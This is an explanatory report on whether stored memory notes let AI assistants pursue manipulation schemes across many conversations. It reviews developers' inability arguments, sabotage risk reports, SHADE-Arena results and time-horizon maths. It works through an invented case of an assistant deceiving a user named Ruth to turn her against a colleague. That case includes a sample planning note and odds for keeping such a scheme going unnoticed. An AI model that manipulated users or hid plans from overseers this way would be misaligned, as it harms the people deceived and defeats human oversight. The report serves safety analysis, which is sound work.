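# Stored notes as a substitute for long-horizon coherence in AI manipulation

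## How an AI model can carry information from one conversation to the next

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces a continuation. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are language models with a conversational interface. An agent is a language model that can also run code, open files or send messages. The developer first trains the model, which fixes the numbers inside it (its weights), and then runs the trained model for all its users at once. A conversation doesn't change the weights, so when it ends, no information from it remains in the model.

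AI safety researchers care about whether a model can carry information between conversations because manipulation, such as turning someone against a friend, usually takes more than one. The case that a model is safe to deploy may rest partly on an inability argument, which holds that the model could not do a certain harm even if it tried. One reason to believe this about a scheme that runs for weeks is that models lose track of what they are doing. But most assistants now save notes from one conversation and supply them to the next. A model that can't keep track of a plan for six weeks might still be able to follow it by rereading it in its notes at the start of each conversation.

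### Why each session starts blank

A session is one conversation or one working period of an agent. When it ends, the only information that carries over is what software has stored outside the model.

Within a session, the model seems to remember what the user typed ten minutes ago because the software sends it the whole conversation again with every new message, along with standing instructions from the developer (the system prompt). The context window is the limited amount of text that a model can read at once. When the user opens a new chat, the software sends none of the old conversation. The same is true of agents. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of the coding agent Claude Code begins with a fresh context window.

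Ireri (2025), in *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember*, compares the context window to human working memory, which can hold only a few items at a time. A person's working memory naturally feeds a long-term memory, but a language model carries nothing from one session to the next unless someone builds a long-term memory for it. This is called persistent memory, and it consists of text or other data that software saves outside the model in one session and supplies to it in later ones. A note is a single item in persistent memory, whether its author is the model, the user, a separate program or an outsider who slipped it in.

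### Write, store, retrieve, act

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, describe the mechanism with two short formulas. They need them to analyse attacks that plant false notes, but the formulas fit any note. The first covers writing and storing:

M′ = M ∪ W(U, M)

U is the input to the current session, meaning the user's message plus any document or web page that comes with it. M is the memory as it stands. W is the writer, which takes in both and produces new notes, or none. M′ is the old memory with the new notes added. The second formula covers retrieving and acting, in a later session:

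y = G(U′, R(U′, M′))

U′ is the new input. The retriever, R, selects notes from M′. The language model, G, processes these notes together with U′ to produce y, which is a reply or, for an agent, an action.

Suppose a user mentions in March that she will move to night shifts in May. The component that writes notes (W) saves this as a line of text on a server. When she asks for an exercise routine in May, the retrieval component (R) fetches the line, the software places it alongside her question, and the model that generates the reply (G) suggests exercising in the afternoon. G's only information from the March conversation is that line of text.

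W may be the model itself, calling a memory tool in mid-conversation, or a separate program that monitors the conversation and decides what to keep. R may be a search for notes that resemble the question, but it is often simpler. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models misuse stored memories, cites system prompts that users have extracted from commercial assistants. These prompts suggest that the software usually adds a fixed set of user memories at the start of every conversation. The ∪ sign only adds notes, whereas real products also rewrite and delete them, so a real M′ can be smaller than M.

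The software carries nothing else from the first session to the second. Anything a long plan needs in the second session must therefore be in the notes, arrive with the new input, or be generated anew by the model. A handoff is the continuation of a task from one session to the next by writing, retrieving and acting on notes. It can fail if W omits important information, R doesn't retrieve it, or G reads it but doesn't act on it.

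### Four kinds of store

Since April 2024, ChatGPT has stored short facts about the user, called saved memories. The user can ask ChatGPT to save a fact, and it also saves some unprompted where that feature is available, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Gemini's equivalent holds lines such as "Remember that I don't own a car", an example from Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. Claude keeps short files by topic. It used to compile its memory after a conversation ended, but it now writes during the chat, a change announced in Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*. The topics include people in the user's work and life, which would include a colleague, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Claude leaves out health, politics and religion unless the user opts in.

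A list like this has room for a manipulative plan, since a plan can fit in two sentences. But the user can open the settings page and read, edit or delete every line, so they could discover the plan. A note that only records information the plan could use, such as that the user was annoyed when a colleague missed a meeting, would survive such an inspection, because an honest assistant might save it too.

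Summaries of past chats are harder to inspect. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that goes through many conversations, composes a picture of the user, and revises it over time. From April 2025, a first version supplemented saved memories, and in June 2026 OpenAI began to roll out a memory system built on a stronger version. The user sees a summary of the result, which OpenAI warns may omit details. Gemini also builds a profile from old chats. Paying users in the US can now view that profile and rewrite it line by line, according to Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you*. Claude can also search old conversations directly, and the search shows up in the chat.

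Going by these descriptions, the model that talks to the user doesn't write the summary itself. A plan of its own would have to get in by way of the transcript, which means voicing enough of it in front of the user for the background process or a later search to pick up. That is a poor hiding place for an intention. It is an excellent record of everything the user has ever said about a colleague. (The background process also runs on a model, and users see only part of what it writes, so one shouldn't rule it out as an author.)

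Free-form files that an agent can edit are much closer to a planner's notebook. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a developer gives Claude a directory in which it can create, read, rewrite, rename and delete files, and the developer's own software stores them. Anthropic automatically adds an instruction to check the directory before doing anything else, record progress, and assume that the context window "might be reset at any moment". For software projects that span several sessions, Anthropic recommends that the model set up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In each later session, the model starts by reading both and ends by updating the log with what it finished and what remains. As far as storage goes, the same routine would work unchanged if the checklist contained steps for winning someone's trust instead of software features.

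The developer can read all of these files. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a service in which several agents can share one store, and a log also records which agent and session each memory came from. The person talking with the model sees the files only if the developer builds a way to display them.

Compaction solves a different problem, which is that a single session can outgrow the context window. The software replaces the older part of the conversation with a compressed version so that the session can continue. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, either the model writes a summary on Anthropic's servers or developers run their own summariser. OpenAI's system returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and that OpenAI calls "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". A compacted session can therefore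 retain a plan in progress, and neither the user nor the developer can read that plan in OpenAI's encrypted item. Compaction ordinarily carries information within one session rather than between sessions, but the effect is much the same if a developer lets one conversation run for weeks. Developers can also combine compaction with stored memory. The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction*, part of the documentation for its model-testing software, describes an option that warns the model to save material to its memory before the conversation is compressed.

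Most of these stores hold ordinary text, which any model can read. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* describes a feature that lets users ask another company's assistant for a summary of the information it has about them and paste the answer into Gemini. A note written by one company's model can therefore end up in the memory of another's. Notes can also outlast the chats they came from, because deleting a chat in ChatGPT or Claude does not necessarily delete its memories.

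### Coherence span and time horizon

People often confuse a model's coherence span with its time horizon. The coherence span is how long the model can consistently pursue one goal before it forgets or confuses the goal. The time horizon is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A model with a 50% time horizon of eight hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take an expert a working day, though the model itself may need twenty minutes.

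Time horizon measures difficulty in units of human labour. A model can fail a long task without losing track of the goal, because one step is too hard. A program can also stick to one goal for years without any skill. For example, a calendar app that sends the same reminder every Monday has a very long coherence span but a time horizon of roughly zero.

Neither measure fits six weeks of manipulation well. Twelve fifteen-minute chats add up to three hours of conversation, and a human manipulator might spend another hour or two thinking, so the whole campaign takes about half a day's work. Most of the six weeks is time between sessions, when the model isn't running. A model's time horizon, whether short or long, is therefore weak evidence of whether it could manage such a campaign. Evaluators may also test a model with compaction or a memory tool switched on, in which case the published figure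 measures the model and its notes together.

### Manipulation, persuasion and drift

Manipulation influences people by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses, while persuasion gives them honest reasons. The difference is the method, not how well it works. For example, truthfully telling someone that a colleague missed a deadline can still be persuasion if it completely changes her mind, while hinting without evidence that he missed it to spite her is manipulation even if she ignores the hint.

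Ireri argues that memory improves personalisation, that personalisation makes a model more persuasive, and that the boundary between usefulness and manipulation therefore becomes dangerously thin. The last step needs more support than the others, because knowing a user well also makes honest advice more effective. Storing personal details doesn't determine whether the model will advise honestly or manipulate.

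Influence can also build up over many sessions without anything directing it. Pulipaka and colleagues use the term memory-induced sycophancy for cases where stored beliefs lead a model to agree with a user when the facts don't warrant it. Suppose a user complains about a colleague and the assistant sympathises. A note records that she finds him unreliable, and the assistant's next reply builds on that note. After six weeks she may distrust him thoroughly, even though the assistant didn't aim for that in any session.

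In a deliberate multi-session strategy, the model chooses what to do in one session for its effect on a later one. For example, it praises a colleague in week one so that its criticism in week four sounds fair. A practical test is whether the early behaviour would change if the model no longer had the later aim. Drift may harm the user just as much, but it needs no plan, so an argument that the model can't carry out long plans applies only to deliberate strategy.

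### Twelve conversations about a colleague

An invented case helps show what such a strategy requires. Ruth talks to an assistant with persistent memory twice a week for six weeks, mostly about work, including emails, schedules and a presentation she has to give with a colleague, Tomas. The assistant aims to make her distrust him. That aim might come from a hostile operator's instructions or from something that went wrong in training.

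In the first two conversations, the assistant only asks Ruth who she works with. In the third, it praises Tomas. In the fifth, it reads a curt email from him and wonders aloud whether he is distancing himself from the project. In the eighth, Ruth mentions that he missed a deadline, and the assistant falsely replies that, by her own account, this is the third time. In the tenth, it suggests that she keep a private record of his lapses. By the twelfth, she is asking whether to drop him from the presentation, and the assistant drafts the message.

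Twelve conversations have eleven handoffs between them. Write Mₖ for the memory after conversation k, with M₀ empty, and the two formulas become a chain:

Mₖ = Mₖ₋₁ ∪ W(Uₖ, Mₖ₋₁)

yₖ = G(Uₖ, R(Uₖ, Mₖ₋₁))

The reply in the eighth conversation depends on M₇, which has to state, or let the model infer, its goal, what it has already told Ruth, how she reacted and what comes next. The lie about the third missed deadline is then one more thing to record. If no note of the lie reaches the ninth conversation and Ruth asks about the two earlier missed deadlines, the model may truthfully tell her that there weren't any.

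Where a note is stored affects who might notice it. "Ruth was annoyed that Tomas missed the deadline" could sit among Ruth's saved facts for months without looking odd. "Next: suggest that Tomas is undermining her" would look odd there, and Ruth could see it whenever she opened the settings page that lists those facts. If the same note were in an agent's own files, perhaps only the developer would ever come across it.

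A similar case can arise innocently. A second assistant, with no aim, also has twelve conversations with Ruth. She complains about Tomas, it agrees with her, its memory fills with her complaints, and in the twelfth conversation she asks the same question about the presentation. Ruth would struggle to tell the two assistants apart. Someone reading the notes might be able to, if the first assistant had written down its aim.

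## Published claims that models cannot sustain a long plan

The company behind Ruth's assistant could argue in two ways that the assistant couldn't turn her against Tomas. It could try the same scheme on volunteers and report that it fails, or it could show that the model lacks a skill the scheme needs, such as sticking to a plan for six weeks. Researchers have worked out what each argument would require, and Anthropic has made the second one in its reports on several Claude models. Most of this work is about a model manipulating its own developer or a government, so applying it to Ruth takes some care.

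### Safety cases and inability arguments

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that deploying a particular system in a particular setting carries acceptable risk. Its writers split a broad claim, such as that a model will not copy its own weights to an outside server, into narrower claims until they have evidence for each one. They can also express acceptable risk as a number, and Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, use the example of at most a one-in-a-million chance per year that the model copies its weights out. They want such a safety case to address manipulation separately, because a model that can't break through the security might still talk an employee into helping.

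They describe three ways to argue that this won't happen. Inability arguments hold that the model couldn't do it, control arguments that safeguards would stop it, and trustworthiness arguments that it wouldn't try. They expect companies to rely on inability while models are weak, then on control, and finally on trustworthiness once models are too capable to control. In July 2025 they thought companies could still use inability arguments, because models were unlikely to manage advanced manipulation.

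An inability argument is attractive because if the model can't do the harm, nobody has to know its goals. But the argument can stop holding when the model improves, or when someone improves the software around it.

### Testing the whole scheme

A direct inability argument relies on a test in which the model tries to do the harmful task and fails. For manipulation, a realistic test needs human participants and a model that is doing its best. Developers train models to refuse manipulative requests, so testers may need a version without that training, or prompts that get round it. A model that recognises the test might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

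Dassanayake and colleagues suggest, as an example of a pass mark, 99% confidence that the model succeeds less than 0.1% of the time on each task. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts on average has a 0.999ⁿ chance of failing n times in a row, which first drops below 1% at n = 4,603. A tester therefore needs about 4,600 independent attempts at each task without a single success. That is expensive but possible for a ten-minute chat. A scheme like the one against Ruth would require 4,600 volunteers and about 55,000 conversations, and the tester would have to justify spending six weeks trying to damage thousands of working relationships.

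A laxer standard requires far fewer volunteers. If 59 volunteers try and none succeeds, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below 5%. But a 5% success rate is still worrying when millions of people use the assistant.

When Dassanayake and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested whether a model could manipulate people towards a goal such as disabling its own oversight, even in a short conversation. Anyone arguing that a model can't manipulate someone over weeks is therefore likely to rely on indirect evidence.

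### Showing that a skill is missing

An indirect inability argument shows that the model lacks a skill that a manipulation scheme requires. Dassanayake and colleagues give an initial list of three such skills. Situational awareness is the model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what people believe and feel, and so how they will react. Strategic planning is the ability to make a plan, change it when something goes wrong, and pursue it "statelessly" across separate copies of the model and separate conversations.

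Doing this "statelessly" is hard because each copy gets no information from the others. It has to arrive at the same plan on its own and guess how much of it has been carried out. An assistant with persistent memory can read the plan in a file instead, so it could follow the plan even if it failed a stateless test completely.

As evidence that planning is weak, they cite work by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. That work measured time horizons, mostly on software tasks, and later models have much longer ones. Even at the time, it didn't apply well to a scheme like the one against Ruth, which takes only a few hours of fairly easy work. They also suggest more relevant evidence, such as a model whose actions don't match its stated plan, or one that drops its strategy during a long interaction. In both cases, though, it matters a lot whether the tester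 let the model keep notes.

Dassanayake and colleagues anticipated this problem in general terms. A model can become more capable after its evaluation if someone gives it tools, trains it further or improves its scaffolding, the software that runs the model and feeds it information. They therefore want conservative thresholds, with a buffer for the improvements a developer expects. Persistent memory is one such improvement. A developer who tests a model without it has to guess how much notes will help and set the buffer to match. It would be simpler to test the model with the memory system it will have, and to test again whenever that system changes.

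They also warn that strength in one skill can make up for weakness in another. A model that reads people very well but plans badly might still manipulate them in short conversations. An indirect argument fails if the list of necessary skills misses another way to do the harm, so they prefer direct tests where possible.

Dassanayake and colleagues judged that models of the time "probably lack the capability for sustained real-world manipulation campaigns". One of their examples is a slow scheme in which an AI system doing safety research earns its colleagues' trust with good work, then asks for wider access, tailoring each request to what it has learned from past interactions with the colleague it is asking. They didn't treat memory as the deciding factor, but an assistant that forgets everyone at the end of each session could hardly tailor its requests this way.

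### Forming a plan, carrying it out, hiding it

People who say that a model can't sustain a long plan may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

These claims may mean that a model can't form a long plan. For example, it never works out that praising Tomas in week one would make criticism in week four sound fair. Notes don't help much with this, because the model has no plan to write down. But they do let a model improve a plan a little at a time, or receive one from someone else.

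These claims may mean that a model can't carry out a plan it has made. It thinks of a scheme in the first conversation but has lost track of it by the ninth, or it makes so many mistakes along the way that the scheme fails. Notes directly address losing track, but they help much less with mistakes, since a model that misjudges someone will still do so when it has notes to consult.

Claims that models cannot sustain a long plan may also mean that models cannot do so without someone noticing. Stored notes can make a plan harder to notice, because a model that reads its plan in a file doesn't need to work it out again in written reasoning that a person might read. But a person might also read the file.

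Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others. A model could be an excellent planner and still always reveal its secrets, or it could keep them for an hour and then forget its goal.

### Tens of minutes: Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's risk reports contain the most detailed public arguments of this type from a developer. They deal with what Anthropic has called sabotage, where a model with powerful access inside an organisation exploits, manipulates or tampers with its systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Manipulating a security engineer could count as sabotage, but turning Ruth against Tomas wouldn't, so Anthropic doesn't claim in these arguments that Claude couldn't do the latter.

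In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, finished in October 2025, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the model was unreliable on highly complex tasks, especially those "requiring more than tens of minutes of autonomous action". This figure refers to how long the model works on its own, so it is closer to a coherence span than to a time horizon. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4 would probably struggle with the many-step plans that most routes to catastrophe require.

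In the examples of unreliability, Opus 4 got two- and three-digit sums wrong, called functions that don't exist in common programming libraries, and tried to receive payments through account numbers it had made up. None of these errors came from forgetting the goal, and keeping notes wouldn't have prevented them. Notes could even prolong an error by preserving a made-up account number for later use.

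Anthropic also argued that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its actions. In the SHADE-Arena test, a model gets an ordinary task and a harmful side task that it must complete without getting caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it couldn't keep the side task out of its reasoning. Anthropic found all this strongly reassuring about harms that need long, reliable and undetected execution, but less reassuring about one-off actions. It thought deliberate underperformance was unlikely, partly because it had trained the model intensively to be reliable.

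Slow manipulation is hard to place on either side of that line. The scheme against Ruth has many steps, but each is a fifteen-minute chat, within the range where Opus 4 worked fairly well. Small errors also do less damage than in an attack on a computer system. If the assistant gets a date wrong, Ruth corrects it and moves on. So the evidence on Opus 4 doesn't show whether a model could connect twelve short sessions into one scheme, which notes might make easier.

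According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic concluded that the overall risk was very low but not negligible for both internal and external use.

### Long-term plans and a survey of sixteen people: Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 made the limit on long plans a headline claim. Claim 4 is that the model is limited in its ability to reason opaquely and to carry out complex long-term plans. These limits, together with Anthropic's safeguards, were expected to make ambitious harmful actions very difficult.

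Opaque reasoning is reasoning that a model does without writing it down. Current language models do much of their step-by-step reasoning by producing text and reading it back, and they can work out far less without it. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was too weak at opaque reasoning to "frequently and consistently rederive a complex plan for sabotage" without giving itself away. By this argument, a model that starts each session with no memory of earlier ones would have to work out its plan again each time, in writing.

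A model with stored notes doesn't have to work out its plan again. Anthropic considered something close to this. It expected that Opus 4.6 generally didn't write in code that people can't read, and doubted that the model could pass complex plans to other copies of itself in hidden messages. It thought this limit probably also holds in sessions that use memory, context compression or subagents (helper copies that take on part of a task). So far as Anthropic answered the notes argument, its answer was that people could read the notes. That addresses whether a model can hide its notes, but a model that can't hide them could still be very good at following them.

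The evidence about long-term plans came mainly from Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 could do AI research. Anthropic asked 16 staff members whether better scaffolding and tools could make the model a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and none of them thought so. They said it still fell short at managing its own work on week-long tasks with the usual ambiguity and at understanding an organisation's priorities. Some also said it had trouble revising its views under new information and keeping track of context across large codebases.

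The survey's question allowed for three months of better tools, so one can't dismiss it as being only about a model without notes. Difficulty revising a plan under new information would also hurt a manipulator. If Ruth made up with Tomas over lunch, a script written two weeks earlier would be useless. Still, the sixteen people surveyed were judging whether a model could do a research job, and a manipulator doesn't need good taste in experiments.

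Anthropic also reported a contrary result. On a task to speed up low-level code, Opus 4.6 reached a 427-fold speedup with a new scaffold, more than double its result under the standard setup. Anthropic's threshold was 300-fold, which it equates with 40 hours of expert work. It took the result as a sign that tooling, more than any basic limit of the model, was holding back some of its abilities, and it called its case for ruling out dangerous autonomy "more tenuous than for any previous model". The scaffold may not have involved memory, but the result illustrates why Dassanayake and colleagues wanted a buffer, which would have had to be large in this case.

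Outside reviewers had similar evidence. METR's March review of the report (METR, 2026) drew partly on its own measurement of Opus 4.6's time horizon on software tasks.

The scenario closest to Ruth's is what Anthropic calls decision sabotage within major governments, in which a model subtly shapes the information that reaches officials and their advisers over many interactions. Anthropic judged that this would require frequent but only moderately complex misaligned actions. Its strongest reason for thinking the risk low was that Opus 4.6 showed no consistent goal that would lead it to try. It also cited governments' cautious use of AI and the chance that officials would notice something odd. It did not list an inability to plan, although it explained that capability limits often support its other reasons indirectly.

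### Could a plan spread without anyone noticing?

Anthropic also argued that, for many of the catastrophes it considered, a model would need to pass a complex plan to other copies of itself, or carry it through a session so long that the software compacts the earlier part. It pointed out that the available channels, such as code and internal messages, are plain text that staff or automated checks may see. If a large piece of a plan reached hundreds of copies within a few days, someone would probably notice it. The first attempt might also fail, or cause erratic behaviour that is easy to spot. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so there would probably be time to intervene.

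This argument is sensible for the case it was built for, but it depends on the plan being large and existing in many copies. The plan against Ruth fits in two sentences and needs to survive eleven handoffs in one user's memory, so there aren't hundreds of copies for somebody to come across.

It also applies better to use inside Anthropic's offices than to a consumer chat app. Anthropic reported no monitoring for sabotage among outside users, apart from the ordinary channels through which users and researchers can report problems, so Ruth herself is the person most likely to find an incriminating note in her case.

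In the same report, Anthropic wrote that some threats would need more long-term agency than it had seen in Opus 4.6, especially if the copies had no detailed plan to share. This suggests that a shared plan would make up for some of the missing ability. Elsewhere, Anthropic considered an attacker who plants detailed instructions in the training data. It doubted how useful these would be, because the model would still have to adapt to circumstances the attacker hadn't foreseen. The same doubt applies to a note that a model writes for itself. The disagreement is over how much of the difficulty lies in remembering the plan and how much in adjusting it.

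### What changed with Claude Mythos Preview

Two months later, in April 2026, Anthropic gave up most of Claim 4 for a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) conceded that the model might be able to do every task the risk scenarios required, given enough computing time, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. For these scenarios, Anthropic therefore generally stopped arguing that the model couldn't form a harmful plan or carry it out with repeated attempts. It still argued that the model couldn't do so covertly and reliably.

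The evidence that models cannot sustain a long plan was decent but not overwhelming. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview completed the side task undetected in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, compared with roughly 0% for earlier models. In another test, Anthropic gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had an AI investigator try to extract it over long conversations. None of the recent Claude models could reliably keep the password secret.

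Anthropic warned that SHADE-Arena and a similar test may be too hard in one respect. The secret is in the prompt, and a model may be more likely to leak something it has just read than a goal that exists only in its weights. A model that works from notes also reads its secret at the start of each session, so the tests match a note-following manipulator better than they match the model with a hidden goal that Anthropic had in mind. Notes could therefore help a model remember its plan but also make it more likely to leak that plan.

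It is unclear how much this protects Ruth. In the password test, an investigator was trying hard to extract the secret, and in SHADE-Arena, a monitor was looking for signs of the side task. Ruth just wants help with a presentation and has no reason to interrogate her assistant. She could easily mistake a slip that a monitor would flag for an odd turn of phrase.

Anthropic left the argument about spreading plans largely unchanged. It omitted the risks from outside use, including the government scenario, because only a small group of customers had access to the model. It rated the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models".

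### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) reorganised the argument around eight main claims about misalignment, none of which is about long-term plans. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the report listed the possibility that this is wrong among its limitations. The analysis again covered use outside the company, but Anthropic considered catastrophic harm from it unlikely compared with harm from internal use.

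The rating for misalignment also rose, from very low to low. In a later document on its Claude 5.1 models, Anthropic attributed the rise to greater uncertainty after models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. So the higher rating doesn't reflect a discovery about planning, memory or manipulation.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, anything that extends what a model can do, possibly including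 better notes, weakens that reason.

### Thresholds for manipulation itself

None of these reports treats the manipulation of ordinary people as a separate catastrophic risk. Anthropic's company-wide *Risk Report* (February 2026) has four categories: sabotage, automated research, and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says it deals with other harms through its usage policy and other research. In April 2025, OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks.

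Google DeepMind does have a separate threshold for harmful manipulation, which it added in September 2025 to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy it uses to manage severe risks (now at version 3.1). A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe, large-scale harm as the likely result. The threshold concerns a hostile person using the model, whereas Anthropic's reports deal with a model acting on its own aims, and Ruth's assistant could be a case of either.

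This threshold depends on how much the model changes people. A model could cross it without planning anything, so evidence that a model loses track of its goals is not enough to show that it falls below the threshold. Google DeepMind has run experiments with human participants, the direct kind of evidence that Dassanayake and colleagues prefer. If the assistant has memory, the important detail in these experiments is how often each participant uses it. The model has no notes about a participant in their first conversation, so a weak effect there can't rule out a stronger effect in a later one.

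## The theoretical argument that notes can replace a plan held in mind

Human planners rarely hold a long plan in mind from start to finish. A builder checks the drawings each morning, and a salesman reads a customer's file before he calls. The notes argument is that a language model can work the same way. If it writes down what it is doing, it has to stay on track for only one session at a time. People who doubt that a model could run a six-week scheme often picture it holding the scheme in mind for all six weeks.

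### Four premises

Applied to Ruth's assistant, the argument has four premises:

1. The scheme divides into short sessions.
2. The model can do its part in each session if it starts with the right information.
3. Notes can hold that information, which includes the goal, what the model has learned about Ruth, what it has told her and what to do next.
4. In each new session, the model will receive the notes and act on them.

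If these are all true, the assistant can pursue the scheme through all twelve conversations, even with a coherence span no longer than one conversation.

Ruth makes premise 1 true by closing the app after fifteen minutes and coming back a few days later. Premise 2 is about skill, which notes do little to supply. A model that can't tell when Ruth is annoyed will fail however well it remembers her. The notes argument therefore doesn't rebut an inability argument based on another missing skill, such as theory of mind.

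The notes for premise 3 can be short. After the fifth conversation, this note would be enough: "Goal: Ruth stops relying on Tomas. She hates lateness and avoids confrontation. Praised him once, then hinted that he is pulling away. She defended him. Next: wait for a missed deadline and treat it as a habit."

Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Even if the software retrieves the note, the model has to treat it as its own plan instead of an odd piece of text, and act on it competently.

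A developer might argue from coherence span that a model can't carry out a six-week scheme because it loses track of its goals after an hour. That conclusion doesn't follow if the assistant has persistent memory. The assistant might still fail, and the developer could defend the inability claim by showing that a premise of the argument about notes is false for its product, for example because the model reliably ignores goals it finds in its notes. But a test of how long the model stays on track without notes would no longer be enough to show inability.

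### The odds for twelve sessions

Some rough numbers show how much depends on whether the scheme can survive a bad session. Suppose that a model is equally likely to go wrong at every moment of a task. Its chance of completing a task of length T is then

2^(−T/h)

where h is the model's 50% time horizon, which works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. T is also in hours of skilled human work. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that this rule fits METR's results on 170 mostly technical tasks about as well as METR's own, more complicated curve. One explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and that agents have to get every one right because they are bad at recovering from mistakes. Ord didn't know whether the rule would hold for other kinds of work, and METR's tasks involved no dealings with anyone else, so its use here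 is only an illustration.

If each of Ruth's conversations takes half an hour of human work, including preparation, the total is six hours. If h is two hours, about twice the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in Ord's data, and the assistant could do everything in one sitting, its chance of success would be 2^(−3), or 12.5%.

Splitting the work into twelve sessions doesn't change the overall chance of success if every session must succeed. A half-hour session succeeds with probability 2^(−0.25), or about 84%, so the chance that all twelve succeed is again 12.5%. If each of the eleven handoffs between sessions works 95% of the time, all of them work only 57% of the time, which lowers the overall chance to about 7%. That is still better than having no notes, because the assistant would then start the second conversation with no record of the scheme.

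If any eight good sessions out of twelve are enough, the chance of success rises to about 97%. With the same 95% reliable handoffs, it is about 93%, provided a failed handoff spoils only the session that follows it. The same figures apply to an eight-step plan where the assistant can repeat a failed step in the next conversation, since it has four conversations to spare.

Much of the scheme against Ruth can survive a failed step in this way. If the assistant praises Tomas and she changes the subject, it can praise him again on Thursday. But if she catches it lying about his missed deadlines, it can't take the lie back. With these numbers, the scheme's chance of success could be anywhere from 7% to 93%, depending on how many steps can fail without ruining the rest.

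The result also depends on the value chosen for h, and later models have much longer time horizons than those in Ord's data. With an h of 24 hours, the chance of getting through all six hours without a failure is already 84%, before counting handoffs.

### Errors that last

The 93% figure depends on failures being independent, meaning that one bad session doesn't make the next more likely to go badly. A corrupted note makes them dependent. If the assistant wrongly records after the fifth conversation that Ruth has agreed that Tomas is undermining her, the sixth and seventh sessions both start from this false record, and each may add notes that build on it.

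If 5% of handoffs corrupt the notes badly enough to ruin every later session, the chance of getting eight good sessions drops from 93% to about 63%, even though handoffs fail just as often as before. A model could undo some of this damage by checking its notes against what Ruth tells it.

Even with perfect notes, the assistant may repeat its mistakes, because the same weights produce every session. If it misjudges Ruth's sense of humour on Monday, it will probably misjudge it on Thursday too. METR's data show a similar pattern. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, cites an analysis of cases where a model attempted the same task several times. The attempts either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. Spare sessions may therefore help less than the 97% figure suggests.

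### Whether a fresh start helps

Splitting the work could also help if models make fewer mistakes early in a session than late in one. Under the half-life rule they don't, because the failure rate is constant. But Ord has since abandoned that assumption. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a newer analysis of METR's data that adds an exponent, k, to the formula:

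2^(−(T/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. Ord puts k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

If the failure rate falls during a session, restarts raise the overall risk of failure, because every new session begins with the riskiest stretch of work. The table gives the odds for Ruth's assistant when h is two hours and handoffs are perfect. The value 1.5 is only an example of a rising rate.

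| Failure rate within a session | One six-hour session | Twelve sessions, all needed | Twelve sessions, any eight enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 26% | 3% | 82% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 12.5% | 12.5% | 97% |
| Rising (k = 1.5) | 3% | 35% | over 99% |

The figures for a falling rate assume that each session starts from scratch. If the rate falls because the model comes to understand the task better, good notes might preserve some of that understanding. If eight good sessions are enough, the odds are high in all three cases. Surviving a bad session matters more here than the shape of the curve.

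Zhao argues that METR's curves can't show whether the failure rate falls. Some tasks are much harder for a model than others that take a person equally long. Averaging over easy and hard tasks produces a curve that looks like a falling failure rate, even if the rate within every task is constant.

Zhao therefore looked at how often two attempts at the same task both succeed. If the failure rate is constant, this should happen as often as a single success on tasks twice as long. If the rate rises, the matching tasks should be less than twice as long. This was true for all five of the strongest models in METR's first public release of this data, which suggests a rising rate. In the second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Even a clear result could instead mean that difficulty for a model grows faster than the time a person needs.

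So it is still unclear whether a fresh start helps, even on software tasks. It also depends on what causes the errors. If a model does worse because its context window has filled up with old mistakes, starting a new session with a short, accurate note would remove them. But a new session won't help if lying to Ruth in week four is just a harder task than praising Tomas in week two.

### What a note leaves out

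One objection to the notes argument is that written notes can't capture everything a manipulator learns about someone. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compares an agent without memory to a person with severe amnesia who keeps old knowledge but can't learn anything new. Such a person could do simple office work from written instructions. But almost every job has subtleties that other employees pick up, such as which errors keep turning up in data entry. A supervisor can keep adding instructions to cover them, but Herd expects this to be maddening.

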